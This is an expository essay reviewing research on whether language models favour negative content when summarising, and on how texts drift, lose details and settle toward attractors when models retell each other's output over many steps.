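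The closest later work is evidence against a negativity bias. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, told Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. In one experiment, the text was a social media post by someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. Each of its five versions expressed a different emotion, either anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. Another language model judged which emotion was strongest in each retelling.

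After ten steps, the judge still classed all the anxious posts and 99% of the angry ones correctly, but only 16% of the disgusted ones. Over the full, much longer chains, the three negative posts became less negative, while the joyful and hopeful ones hardly changed. The anxious posts changed most when the model had to rewrite the final text for a human reader. That step reduced the share that read as mainly anxious from 96% to 27%, and most of the rest read as hopeful.

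This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the overall tone of posts about one person's career, each with a single main emotion, and didn't test whether bad events outlast good ones in the same story. The model, prompt and material all differed from those in the ChatGPT study, and any of these differences could explain why the posts became more cheerful. But the experiment shows that a newer model can soften bad news when it rewrites a text for people, so one early chatbot's biases are a poor basis for predicting how later models will behave.

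## Where would a model get such preferences?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield think ChatGPT's preferences came from its training text. People write about some kinds of content more than others, so that content is more common in text than in the world, and a model that learns to predict the text picks up the same proportions. There is good evidence that base models roughly follow the proportions in their training text, though most of the measurements concern gender or simple facts rather than bad news or gossip. But these proportions don't explain which parts of a story a model cuts, and nobody appears to have traced ChatGPT's choices to its training text. Some of those choices could have simpler explanations.

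### From events to text to model

Suppose that 1,000 events happen in a town and 300 of them are bad. If people write about each bad event twice and every other event once, they produce 600 reports of bad events and 700 of the rest. Bad events then make up 30% of events but 46% of reports. In general, if a share *n* of events is bad and people report bad events *k* times as often as others, the share of reports about bad events is *kn*/(*kn* + 1 − *n*).

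A model that matches these reports perfectly will write about bad events 46% of the time. It adds no negativity, because that rate comes entirely from the events and the people who reported them.

Researchers call this kind of gap between text and the world reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs, so they rarely state the obvious. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, but they may well mention a blue one. Text also overrepresents rare and newsworthy events, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), and models only partly overcome this. People who depend on what others say have the same difficulty. For example, blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflect the inadequate information they get from how sighted people talk about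 animals.

Larger models may depend less on how often their training text mentions something. Earlier studies had found that small models amplified reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. But a model could know that most flights are uneventful and still write mainly about the ones that go wrong, because people write stories about those.

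There is some evidence that models can also pick up habits of human memory from text. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave the base model GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text, and tested whether it could complete a sentence about what Paul has. The model did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list, as people do with lists of words. It also did better on a fact that came with extra detail, even though the question didn't concern that detail.

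GPT-J has the whole list of facts available when it answers, so there is no obvious reason for it to recall the middle ones less well. Janik argues that it learned this pattern from text that people had organised to suit their memories. In another family of models, the smallest showed no advantage for the last facts, although it represented word order in the same way as the larger ones. This suggests that the design alone doesn't produce the effect. The argument is indirect, as Janik acknowledges, because all the available models of similar ability had the same basic design.

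### Comparing a model with its training text

Researchers can measure the last step of the route directly only if the model's training text is public. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo, a fairly small model trained on a public collection called Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted words such as "she" and "he" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. The researchers then gave the base model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted the gendered words in what it wrote.

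The base model's output followed the training text closely but was somewhat more lopsided. On average, occupations were 25 percentage points away from an even gender split in the training text and 35 points away in the output. In architecture and engineering, for example, the share of women was about 7 points lower in the output than in the text.

A model doesn't always copy the frequency of each word this way. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where many nouns have a masculine and a feminine form. None of the systems' choices closely matched how often each form of a word appeared in their training data. It makes sense that frequency mattered less here, since a translation system has a speaker's words to work from, whereas OLMo had only the start of a sentence.

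### How generation can sharpen a preference

A model that has learned the right proportions can still produce the wrong ones, because it only supplies probabilities and a separate procedure picks each token. That procedure has a setting called temperature, *T*. It raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures shift probability towards tokens that were already likely.

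Suppose that, in some context, the training text uses "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%, and a model learns these proportions exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both probabilities, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, and divides each by their total, 0.52. "He" now has a probability of about 69% and "she" has 31%. Close to a temperature of zero, the program would choose "he" almost every time. At both temperatures, the output is more lopsided than the training text.

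Lowering the temperature makes the more common option even more common, and in the town's reports, other news is more common than bad news. If each report depended on a single choice between the two, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the share of bad news from 46% to 42%. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't automatically strengthen a bias towards bad news.

In practice, the program samples tokens rather than good or bad news, which can reverse the result. Suppose a travel story can continue with a delay, at 45%, or with one of eleven pleasant surprises, at 5% each, and that every option starts with a different token. Good news is more likely overall, at 55%. But at a temperature of 0.5, the delay's share rises to 88%, because squaring the probabilities shrinks the small ones proportionally more than the large one. If stories go wrong in fewer ways than they go right, a low temperature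 will make them gloomier. Nobody seems to have checked whether stories follow this pattern.

Thaler and colleagues tried four settings, including a temperature of 0.7, and found little practical difference between them. The setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. That doesn't rule out sharpening, because a temperature of 0.7 only turns a 60/40 split into 64/36, and a shift of a few points is hard to see when occupations differ so much. Sharpening would also raise the share of women in occupations they dominate and lower it in the rest. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used ChatGPT's default settings throughout, so their results can't show whether sharpening played a part.

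### Can training exaggerate a pattern?

The idea that a model can exaggerate patterns in its training data became well known through work on pictures. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to identify what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in 84% of the system's answers for new pictures. Across all activities, the skew towards one gender grew by an average of 5 percentage points, although it grew for fewer than half of them.

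Guessing can produce a jump of this size even if the system learned nothing wrong. Suppose it can identify the cook's gender in half of the pictures and has to guess in the other half. If it always guesses the more common answer, it labels the cook a woman in 67% of the clear pictures and all of the unclear ones, or about 84% overall. The real system's mistakes were surely less tidy, but a system that always gives its best guess will give the common answer too often, as a model does at a temperature near zero.

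Later work supports this for a second set of pictures in the same study, which showed everyday objects. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) noticed that the system answered "man" for 75.6% of the people, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted the cut-off for that answer until the rates matched, the average amplification fell from 4 percentage points to 0.1, a larger drop than Zhao and colleagues had achieved with a much more complicated remedy.

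Wang and Russakovsky also found a flaw in the original measure. It treated ovens as associated with men because men appeared in 56% of the pictures with an oven. But the whole collection had about two and a half times as many men as women, so women appeared with ovens more often than expected. When the system exaggerated the association between ovens and women, the measure recorded a decrease in bias.

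Training conditions affect how much a model amplifies a bias, though. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created an artificial correlation by inverting pictures more often in one class than in the other. The classifiers exaggerated the correlation when it was partial. They exaggerated it less when the training set was very small or very large, and more when the model was too small for the task or larger than necessary. Early in training, the effect was strong if inversion was easier to recognise than the class itself. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed simple statistical models mathematically and likewise found that there may be an amount of training that avoids amplification.

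These were mostly image classifiers giving one answer per picture, so the results don't carry over directly to a language model. Next-token training rewards accurate probabilities. If 46% of stories of some kind end badly, a model that expects 60% will do worse on average than one that expects 46%. A language model might still rely too much on an easy clue, such as an alarming word, when it can't tell what matters in a text, but this is only an analogy with the inverted pictures.

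Some apparent amplification comes from comparing a model with the wrong part of its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In one example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those the model produced. But people often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A prompt for "a photo of an engineer" resembles captions that don't mention gender, and women were also only 10% of the engineers in training pictures with such captions.

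| What Seshadri and colleagues compared the model's pictures with | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All training pictures whose caption named the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only those whose caption didn't mention gender | 8.7 |
| Only those whose caption was also worded like the prompt | 4.4 |
| The training pictures, with their exact captions used as prompts | 0.7 |

The same problem may affect OLMo. Dolma includes sentences that mention a woman engineer because she is a woman, while the prompts for OLMo contained no such cue. This mismatch could explain some of the 10-point gap between text and output. To test fairly whether a model exaggerates bad news in stories about flights, researchers would have to compare its stories with other stories about flights, rather than with all its training text.

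### Why would a model keep the broken seatbelt?

So far, the model has been writing with little to go on, but ChatGPT had a complete story about a flight and had to shorten it. The fact that 46% of all text is negative doesn't help a model choose which events to keep, so to favour the bad ones, it must have learned that they are worth keeping.

A model with this second preference would apply the human bias again to text already shaped by it. If it shortened the town's reports and was twice as likely to keep bad ones as the rest, the share of bad ones would rise from 46% to 63%. The model would magnify the bias in the text, but no more than a human editor with the same preference would.

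*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that frequency decides what a model keeps. The study had 13 models shorten medical abstracts, parts of research papers and meeting transcripts to between 10 and 200 words, then checked which questions each summary could still answer. The models had consistent priorities. Some fairly rare information in the medical abstracts, such as harmful side effects, which only 26% of the abstracts reported, regularly appeared in the summaries.

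A model may instead have learned what human summaries keep. Its training text includes articles with headlines, papers with abstracts, and plot summaries of novels. If news headlines focus on crashes and leave out safe landings, a model could learn to do the same. The preference would still come from human choices, but it would reflect the conventions of certain kinds of writing rather than a general taste for bad news. The salience study found only a weak match between what models kept and what 18 human experts considered important. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since rating a question's importance is not the same as writing a summary.

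Bad events may also survive because the plot depends on them, as the upgrade depends on the broken seatbelt. People favour what is central to a story. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, tested recall of eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses. They used a language model to convert each clause and each whole story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close each clause was to its story. In most stories, people best remembered the clauses closest in meaning to the whole, and these clauses together usually made a good summary. This relationship was weaker in longer stories. Trabasso and Sperry had earlier found that the number of causal links between a clause and the rest of the story best predicted recall.

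Georgiou and colleagues showed participants individual clauses and asked whether each had been in the story. Participants recognised the least-recalled clauses nearly as often as the best-recalled ones, so they hadn't simply forgotten the minor clauses. Much of the selection seems to happen when people reconstruct the story, not when they store it. A model that has the full text can make the same kind of selection without forgetting anything.

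The prompt is another possible cause. ChatGPT kept the warnings about running shoes when asked to choose advice for a friend. The prompt to shorten the flight story gave less guidance, but a model might still treat it as a request for the main problems and how they turned out.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Why the model keeps bad events | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
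| It has a general preference for bad news | Bad events survive better even when they are side details | Write each story twice, once with a bad event driving the plot and once with a good one |
| It keeps what is central to the plot | Good events survive better when they drive the plot | Use the same pairs of stories |
| It copies human summaries | The preference changes with the kind of text | Put the same events in a news report, a reference letter and a holiday diary |
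| It follows the prompt | The preference changes with the purpose of the summary | Ask for a safety briefing, a bedtime story and a neutral summary of one text |

All of these experiments should vary the order of events. Janik's results suggest that a model may favour material near the beginning or end regardless of its content, and the gossip about Nancy came last in the merged story.

More than one explanation could be right. The plot explains the seatbelt well, and the prompt explains the warnings about shoes. Neither explains as easily why ChatGPT turned ambiguous events into bad ones. When a young man takes an old woman's bag at an airport, a model trained on many stories about theft may well describe this as another theft. The proportion of such stories in the training text could matter here, because the model has to fill in what the story leaves open.

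A stronger test would change the training text. Researchers could train two small models on the same articles, but add summaries that favour bad events for one model and summaries that favour good events for the other. They would keep the overall share of bad news equal. If the models then made opposite choices in new stories, they must have learned those choices from the summaries. If both still favoured bad events, the summaries couldn't be the whole explanation.

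### When fine-tuning pulls the other way

Fine-tuning can weaken or reverse what a base model learned from its training text. People who rate a model's answers often prefer ones that are polite, encouraging and unlikely to offend, so a model trained on text containing a lot of bad news could still learn to give cheerful answers.

Thaler and colleagues found a reversal of this kind for gender. They compared the base version of OLMo with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on example answers and the second also on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The version trained only on example answers was more balanced, while the second over-represented women in most occupations. The second version's average distance from an even split was 25 percentage points, the same as in Dolma, the training text, but mostly in the opposite direction. In architecture and engineering, its share of women was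 51 points higher than in Dolma.

The fine-tuning data is a likely reason. Gendered words were more evenly balanced in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones, so the training may have rewarded balance. Some stereotyping remained, since the share of women generally rose least in manual work. The researchers had to use unfinished sentences for the base model and questions for the others, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.

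Work on machine-written literature found a similar preference for the conventional. In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Heuser gave the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 the first five lines of real poems and asked for the rest. Only 4% of the poems by postwar poets in his collection rhymed, but about 10% of the base model's completions of postwar poems did, and about 60% of the fine-tuned model's. Heuser excluded completions that the models seemed to have memorised.

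The amount of rhyme in the training text doesn't seem to explain this. Heuser checked which poems appeared in the training data of several models and found that they were no more likely to rhyme than poems that didn't appear. The check recorded only whether a poem was present, so it would not have detected a few famous rhyming poems being repeated thousands of times. But the two versions of Llama were first trained on the same text, so the gap between them must come mainly from fine-tuning.

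Heuser also asked models to recall which authors the publisher Random House had published between 1950 and 2000. White authors made up about half of the models' lists, but the true share was 90% to 95%. Heuser describes this as an idealised past, more inclusive than the real one. The prompt may have encouraged this result by asking for each author's race and listing the possible answers, and he didn't compare base and fine-tuned models on this task. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply repeat the proportions in their training text.

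Fine-tuning can change how a model produces a bias, even when the training is unrelated to it. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) identified the connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2 that contributed most to biased statements about nationality and gender. These connections were concentrated in a few layers, but they changed after fine-tuning, even on unrelated material. Disabling them reduced the bias but also affected other language tasks, such as recognising names, so a developer can't count on removing an unwanted preference without affecting anything else.

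ChatGPT was already fine-tuned when it favoured the bad events in the flight story, so fine-tuning doesn't always remove that preference. Fine-tuning may affect the tone of a summary more than its content. For example, a model can keep the broken seatbelt but call it "a small problem with her seat", and a coder counting events would still count it as kept. An effect on tone might help explain why Gemini made anxious posts more hopeful when it rewrote them for people, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

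Researchers could separate the effects by giving the same stories to a base model and its fine-tuned version, then scoring which events survive and the tone of the wording. The base model may not follow a request for a summary, but it could continue a page of stories, each followed by a short version. Perez and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, but didn't count the events that survived.

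## What happens when models retell each other's text many times?

If a model slightly favours one kind of content, a long series of retellings could turn that preference into a severe distortion. ChatGPT's three-step chains were too short to show whether this happens. In longer chains, texts usually change quickly and then settle, often in a similar state wherever they started. Where they settle depends heavily on the instruction. In the longest experiments, the texts became shorter and blander, and unhappy ones often became more cheerful, which a growing negativity bias would not produce. But nobody appears to have followed good and bad events from the same story through a long chain of models, so the preference found in ChatGPT's summaries has not been tested over many retellings.

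### Why a small gap doesn't grow forever

If each retelling keeps 90% of the bad news in a story and 80% of the good news, then after ten retellings 35% of the bad news remains (0.9¹⁰) but only 11% of the good news (0.8¹⁰). A story that began with equal amounts of each would now be 76% bad news, even though a reader might not notice the difference between 90% and 80% in a single summary.

After 50 retellings, bad news would outnumber good news by about 360 to one. But only 0.5% of the bad news would be left, so a story that began with 100 bad items would contain half a bad item on average.

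Real chains lose content quickly at first, then much more slowly. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article along chains of 100 steps and tracked 26 details. Roughly 9 details were left by about step 20, and an average of 8.8 survived to the end. If the chains had kept losing the same proportion every 20 steps, about a tenth of one detail would have remained.

One reason is that some details are much easier to lose than others. Once those are gone, the model keeps most of the rest at every step. The text also gets shorter, to about 50 words in this case, and a note that short needs little further cutting when the task is to pass on its important parts. A content bias can therefore have most of its effect in the early retellings and little after that.

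A chain can also settle because retellers replace lost details with guesses, as people did in the experiments on stereotypes. The text then drifts towards what the retellers expect.

### Drifting towards what learners expect

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically how languages change as each generation learns from the last, and what they eventually become. In their model, a learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and then produces sentences for the next learner.

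Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible language a probability before the learner has heard anything. After hearing data *d*, the learner updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule. The new probability of language *h* is proportional to *P*(*d*|*h*) × *P*(*h*), which is how likely the data would be under that language multiplied by the language's prior probability.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if learners choose a language at random, in proportion to these updated probabilities, the chance that a learner speaks a given language converges over the generations to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. Once one generation's languages match the prior, their sentences occur exactly as often as the next learners expect. Averaging the updated probabilities over those sentences then gives back the prior, so the next generation's languages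 match it too.

To illustrate with the ferry article, suppose every reader starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that the ferry line is in trouble. Each reader reaches a conclusion, then writes an account that supports that conclusion 80% of the time and the opposite one otherwise. The next reader sees only this account.

By Bayes's rule, an account that suggests trouble raises the next reader's probability of trouble to 86%, and one that suggests all is well lowers it to 27%. A reader has a 74% chance of concluding that the line is in trouble if the previous reader did, and a 39% chance if the previous reader concluded that all was well. If the first reader in a chain concludes that all is well, the chance that a later reader concludes there is trouble is therefore 39% after one step, 53% after two and 57% after three. If the first reader concludes that there is trouble, the chance is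 74%, 65% and 62%. Both chains approach 60%.

The outcome changes if readers always choose the more likely conclusion instead of choosing each conclusion in proportion to its probability. The table shows the long-run share of readers who think the line is in trouble.

| How readers choose | Accounts are 80% reliable | Accounts are 55% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the probabilities | 60% | 60% |
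| Always the more likely conclusion | 50% | 100% |

Readers who always choose the likelier conclusion follow the account when accounts are 80% reliable, and their prior has no effect. When accounts are only 55% reliable, the prior outweighs every account, so all these readers conclude that the line is in trouble. The chain has then magnified a mild expectation into a certainty. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly describes how cultural transmission may turn weak learning biases into nearly universal features of real languages.

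The result about priors also requires that all learners have the same prior and learn in the same way, and that each learns only from the previous generation. The chain must be able to move from any language to any other. If it can get stuck in more than one language, the one it ends in depends on where it started.

People seem to follow the theory fairly well in simple tasks. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, people who learn a mathematical relationship from one another tend to converge on a preferred form, such as a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw. The paper also reports that AI systems that turn pictures into words and back drift towards generic images.

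Chains of one language model meet some of the theory's conditions, because every copy has the same expectations and receives only the previous text. But a model asked to retell a story can copy much of it, while the learners in the theory have to infer a pattern and produce new examples. A chain can also get stuck on a short text that the model repeats almost unchanged, and chains that start from different stories can get stuck on different texts.

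It is also unclear whether models choose answers in proportion to their probabilities. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a model does this or makes the same choice every time. This matters for *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which applies the theory in reverse by running chains to infer a model's prior expectations. If the model always picks the most likely answer, the end of the chain may exaggerate those expectations.

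### Six models and fifty retellings

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues measured convergence without assuming that models have priors. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, with 20 texts written by people. The models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, task and text, or 1,800 chains in all.

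Automatic tools scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each model and task, the researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its original one:

*x*′ = *I* + *s* × *x*

Here *x* is the score at the start, *x*′ is the score after 50 steps, and *I* and *s* are the intercept and slope of the line. The attractor is the score that no longer changes, so *x*′ = *x*. Then *x* = *I* + *s* × *x*, which puts the attractor at *I*/(1 − *s*). Every further 50 steps multiply the score's distance from the attractor by *s*. If *s* is between 0 and 1, the score gets steadily closer to the attractor, and the researchers define the attractor's strength as 1 − *s*.

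Suppose *I* is 0.24 and *s* is 0.6 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, and its strength is 0.4.

| Steps | Gloomy text | Cheerful text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Both texts approach 0.6, one from below and the other from above. The earlier model of forgetting and stereotyped guesses works the same way. The amount of forgetting sets the strength, and the retellers' expectations set the position.

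Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every model, task and property. Any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, so the attractors' strength is more informative than their existence. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and toxic texts quickly became almost entirely inoffensive. Attraction was weakest when models had to preserve the meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from the text, and strongest when they continued it. This pattern also held in a further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction gave.

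Positivity changed little when models rephrased texts. In the two tasks that gave models more room to invent, the attractors were more positive. This is some evidence against a general drift towards negativity, but the tool scored the tone of the whole text, not which events the models kept.

The straight line can also hide what happens to individual texts. With both Llama models, positivity scores clustered around two values, so a line fitted to these scores might place the attractor between the two, where few texts end up.

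A model's first retelling wasn't always a good guide to its later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Reading difficulty was similar after one retelling but changed considerably later. Nearly all the change in ChatGPT's three summaries came at the first step, but this pattern may not be typical of longer chains or freer tasks.

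Perez and colleagues also compared the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. Fine-tuning made the texts settle at a shorter length and a higher reading difficulty. It strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but hardly changed the levels of toxicity and positivity at which the texts settled. The base models already drifted towards inoffensive text, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mild tone in these two models.

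### What remains of a news article

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 chains of 100 steps for every text, using the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received the same request to share the important parts. At the end, the model rewrote the last version for a human reader.

The news article reported that the city of Riverside would spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The city's name survived in every chain, and amounts of money and quantities generally did too. Only about a third of the dates and a third of the details about the council's vote survived. Most quotations, claims and hedges (phrases that express doubt, such as "likely to increase") disappeared within a few steps. Rewriting the text for a human restored almost none of the lost information.

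Most of the article's bad news disappeared during the retellings. A councilman had said that the timetable was unrealistic and the budget would probably rise, and the mayor had acknowledged concerns about other priorities. Five of the seven quotations, claims and hedges that the researchers tracked were critical or cautious. If Gemini strongly favoured bad news, these five should have lasted better. However, they were opinions about the project, while the details that survived best were basic facts, so whether a statement was fact or opinion may have mattered more than whether it was good or bad news.

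Repeated retelling can also remove disagreement. Another text set out three views on how organisations should use personal data and said that each involved trade-offs. After 100 retellings, the versions kept fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. The model increasingly replaced "some people argue" with frameworks, numbered points and advice.

How much of an argument survives also depends on what else is in the text. In an experiment about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, Ghafouri and Ferrara listed eight key terms for each argument and checked how many remained after retelling. When the text contained only the argument about the university's reputation, 38% of that argument's terms survived. When it also contained three other arguments, only 15% did. In the combined text, 29% of the terms survived for the safety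 argument, which warned of violence, and 27% for the free-speech argument, so the warning had no clear advantage over an equally prominent argument that wasn't a warning.

### Moderate certainty and muted feelings

When Gemini repeatedly retold texts that expressed very different levels of confidence, the retellings ended up with similar levels. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight. The link was "speculative" in the most cautious version, while weight loss was a "biological certainty" in the most extreme. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of certainty. After 100 retellings, all ten had settled near 4.4.

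The average gap between the more cautious five and the more confident five shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. In the straight-line model, that is a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of about 0.92. This strong pull tones down boasts, but it also makes guesses sound more certain. After enough retellings, a reader could hardly tell a tentative finding from a firm one by its wording.

Emotional intensity fell too, but not to the same level in every text. In five posts about changing jobs, intensity on a seven-point scale started between 2.3 and 6.75 and ended between 1.06 and 3.65. The second most intense post dropped from 5.05 to 1.50, below two posts that had started much calmer. It also went from one of the most positive posts to slightly negative, perhaps because the model kept words such as "terrified" and lost the excitement around them.

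### Disgust turns into hope

For posts that expressed anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope, the table gives the share in which the language model acting as judge still found the original emotion strongest.

| Original emotion | Still strongest after 100 steps | Still strongest after rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
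| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety survived at least as well as joy did, so Gemini didn't simply remove unpleasant feelings at every step. Most of the hopeful posts became joyful, which is a small change. Disgust almost vanished. After 100 steps, the judge classed 61% of the posts that started out disgusted as hopeful and 33% as anxious.

Some of the change in tone is probably real. When the judge rated how strongly each emotion came across, hope increased even in the angry and anxious posts. But the judge's labels may exaggerate the change, because it had to choose one of the five emotions and couldn't call a post neutral. All the posts announced a new job and a move to Seattle. If the model removed the disgust and kept the announcement, "hope" might be the closest label left, even for a flat statement of fact.

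After the single rewrite for a person, 55% of the originally anxious posts and 37% of the originally angry ones read as mainly hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that addressing a human brings out the model's training to be helpful, and that the model treats "helpful" as "positive". This is plausible, but they didn't try the same instruction on the original posts. If those posts also became hopeful after one rewrite, the hundred earlier steps would explain little of the change.

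The size of the shift is uncertain because two of the paper's tables give different figures. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the disgusted posts score 4.09 after 100 steps in one table and 4.93 in the other. The anxious posts score 2.05 and 2.55. Both kinds of post started near 1, so they became more positive in both tables. The anxious posts rose to 5.14 when the model rewrote them for a human.

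All these results come from one model, and most of the experiments used only one or two topics, so they may not hold for other models or topics. A model used as the judge may also wrongly score the loss of a few strong words as a change of feeling, so human judgements of the texts are a useful check.

### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five experiments. Some read the original texts, and others read versions that had gone through all 100 steps and the final rewrite.

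Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Both groups did well on questions about the project's cost and the level of public support. But only 2% of those who read the retold version knew how many jobs the project would create, and 1% could name the councilman who opposed it, because the chain had removed these facts. Readers seemed to notice that something was missing, since they rated the retold version as less informative. Support for the project did not differ significantly between the groups.

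The cautious and confident passages about sweeteners lost content in retelling, but readers found both more credible and more convincing afterward. Trust in the confident passage rose from 3.19 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale. However, the researchers had written the originals to sound hesitant or overconfident, so an editor might have improved them too. The result doesn't show that retelling would make a well-written article more credible.

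After retelling, readers found the arguments about the controversial speaker much less balanced. Their agreement that the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale. Readers of the retold versions rated safety as more important than readers of the original did, but rated free speech about the same. This is the closest the experiments come to showing a growing concern with threats, but the safety argument had survived only about as well as the free-speech argument. Support for hosting the speaker did not change, and readers of the retold versions were less confident in their opinions.

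People also found the retold emotional posts less genuine and felt less connected to their authors. This supports the finding that the chains weakened emotion, but it doesn't confirm that particular feelings turned into hope, because the readers didn't classify the emotions.

No group read a text that the model had rewritten only once. The experiments therefore can't separate the effects of a hundred retellings from those of the final rewrite. This matters because a person is much more likely to read a model's first summary of a text than the hundredth in a series.

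### "As accurately as possible"

The wording of an instruction can change how quickly a text drifts. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 15 copies of a model pass on ten short stories. GPT-4 preserved their meaning much better than GPT-3.5. Both models lengthened the stories. In contrast, people usually shorten a story, and Gemini cut its article to a quarter of its original length.

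These results also depended on how the retellings were judged. For GPT-3.5, a program that measured similarity in meaning counted 76% of the retellings as distorted, compared with 46% for human judges and 37% for other language models. An automatic score may be good enough to compare two models but still give a poor estimate of how much meaning either one loses.

*The PIMMUR Principles* points out that the models were instructed to relay the information "as accurately as possible". The high accuracy might therefore show that models follow instructions, not that they naturally preserve a story. When the researchers removed that phrase, the retellings moved away from the original significantly faster.

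The chains with no instruction about accuracy did not differ significantly from those told to be as inaccurate as possible (*p* = 0.079), which the researchers take as a sign that the original accuracy came from the prompt. But the p-value was close to the usual threshold, and the estimated difference was too uncertain to show that the two conditions were the same. The first comparison is better evidence because it shows that asking for accuracy helps, at least with the model they tested.

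No instruction is completely neutral, though. "Share the important parts" tells a model to select details, and "take inspiration" invites it to invent them. If the prompt doesn't ask for accuracy, the model has to guess what the user wants. A chain of retellings therefore can't show a single natural tendency that applies to every task.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also criticises telephone games in which models paraphrase the text in front of them instead of retelling it from memory. The criticism is a good reason not to treat these games as simulations of human gossip. It matters less for predicting what happens when software passes a text from one model to another, because those models may also paraphrase text in front of them.

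### Summaries of summaries

An experiment with models from late 2026 shows how much of the loss comes from working from the previous summary instead of the original material. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models explore small text-based games with hidden rules. Eight agents played in turn, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Each agent could add its own discoveries, so the chain could gain information as well as lose it.

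When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89% of the time. If a rule was missing, the next note supplied it 14% of the time. With 11% of the correct rules lost at each step, losses and gains balance when 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, of the rules are present. The actual share levelled off at about 50%. The calculation is rough because it treats wrong statements as missing, but it shows how the share of rules present can settle well above zero even though some are lost at every step.

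In other chains, the agent writing the note could read the full record of earlier games, but the next agent still received only 300 characters. Liu tested this for each model on the ten games where passing notes had hurt its performance most, compared with a single agent that remembered everything. Access to the record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

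Changing the instruction helped much less. Liu asked the writers to revise the previous note, record their evidence, or list what was confirmed and what was still uncertain, but none of these made much difference. An instruction can affect what a model keeps from the text it has, but the model can't use it to recover what an earlier note left out. The agents in this experiment had to work out rules rather than retell a story, so the percentages may not apply to news or gossip. An equivalent test for stories would give every model the original text along with the latest version and check whether the retellings keep the quotations, expressions of doubt and disgusting details.

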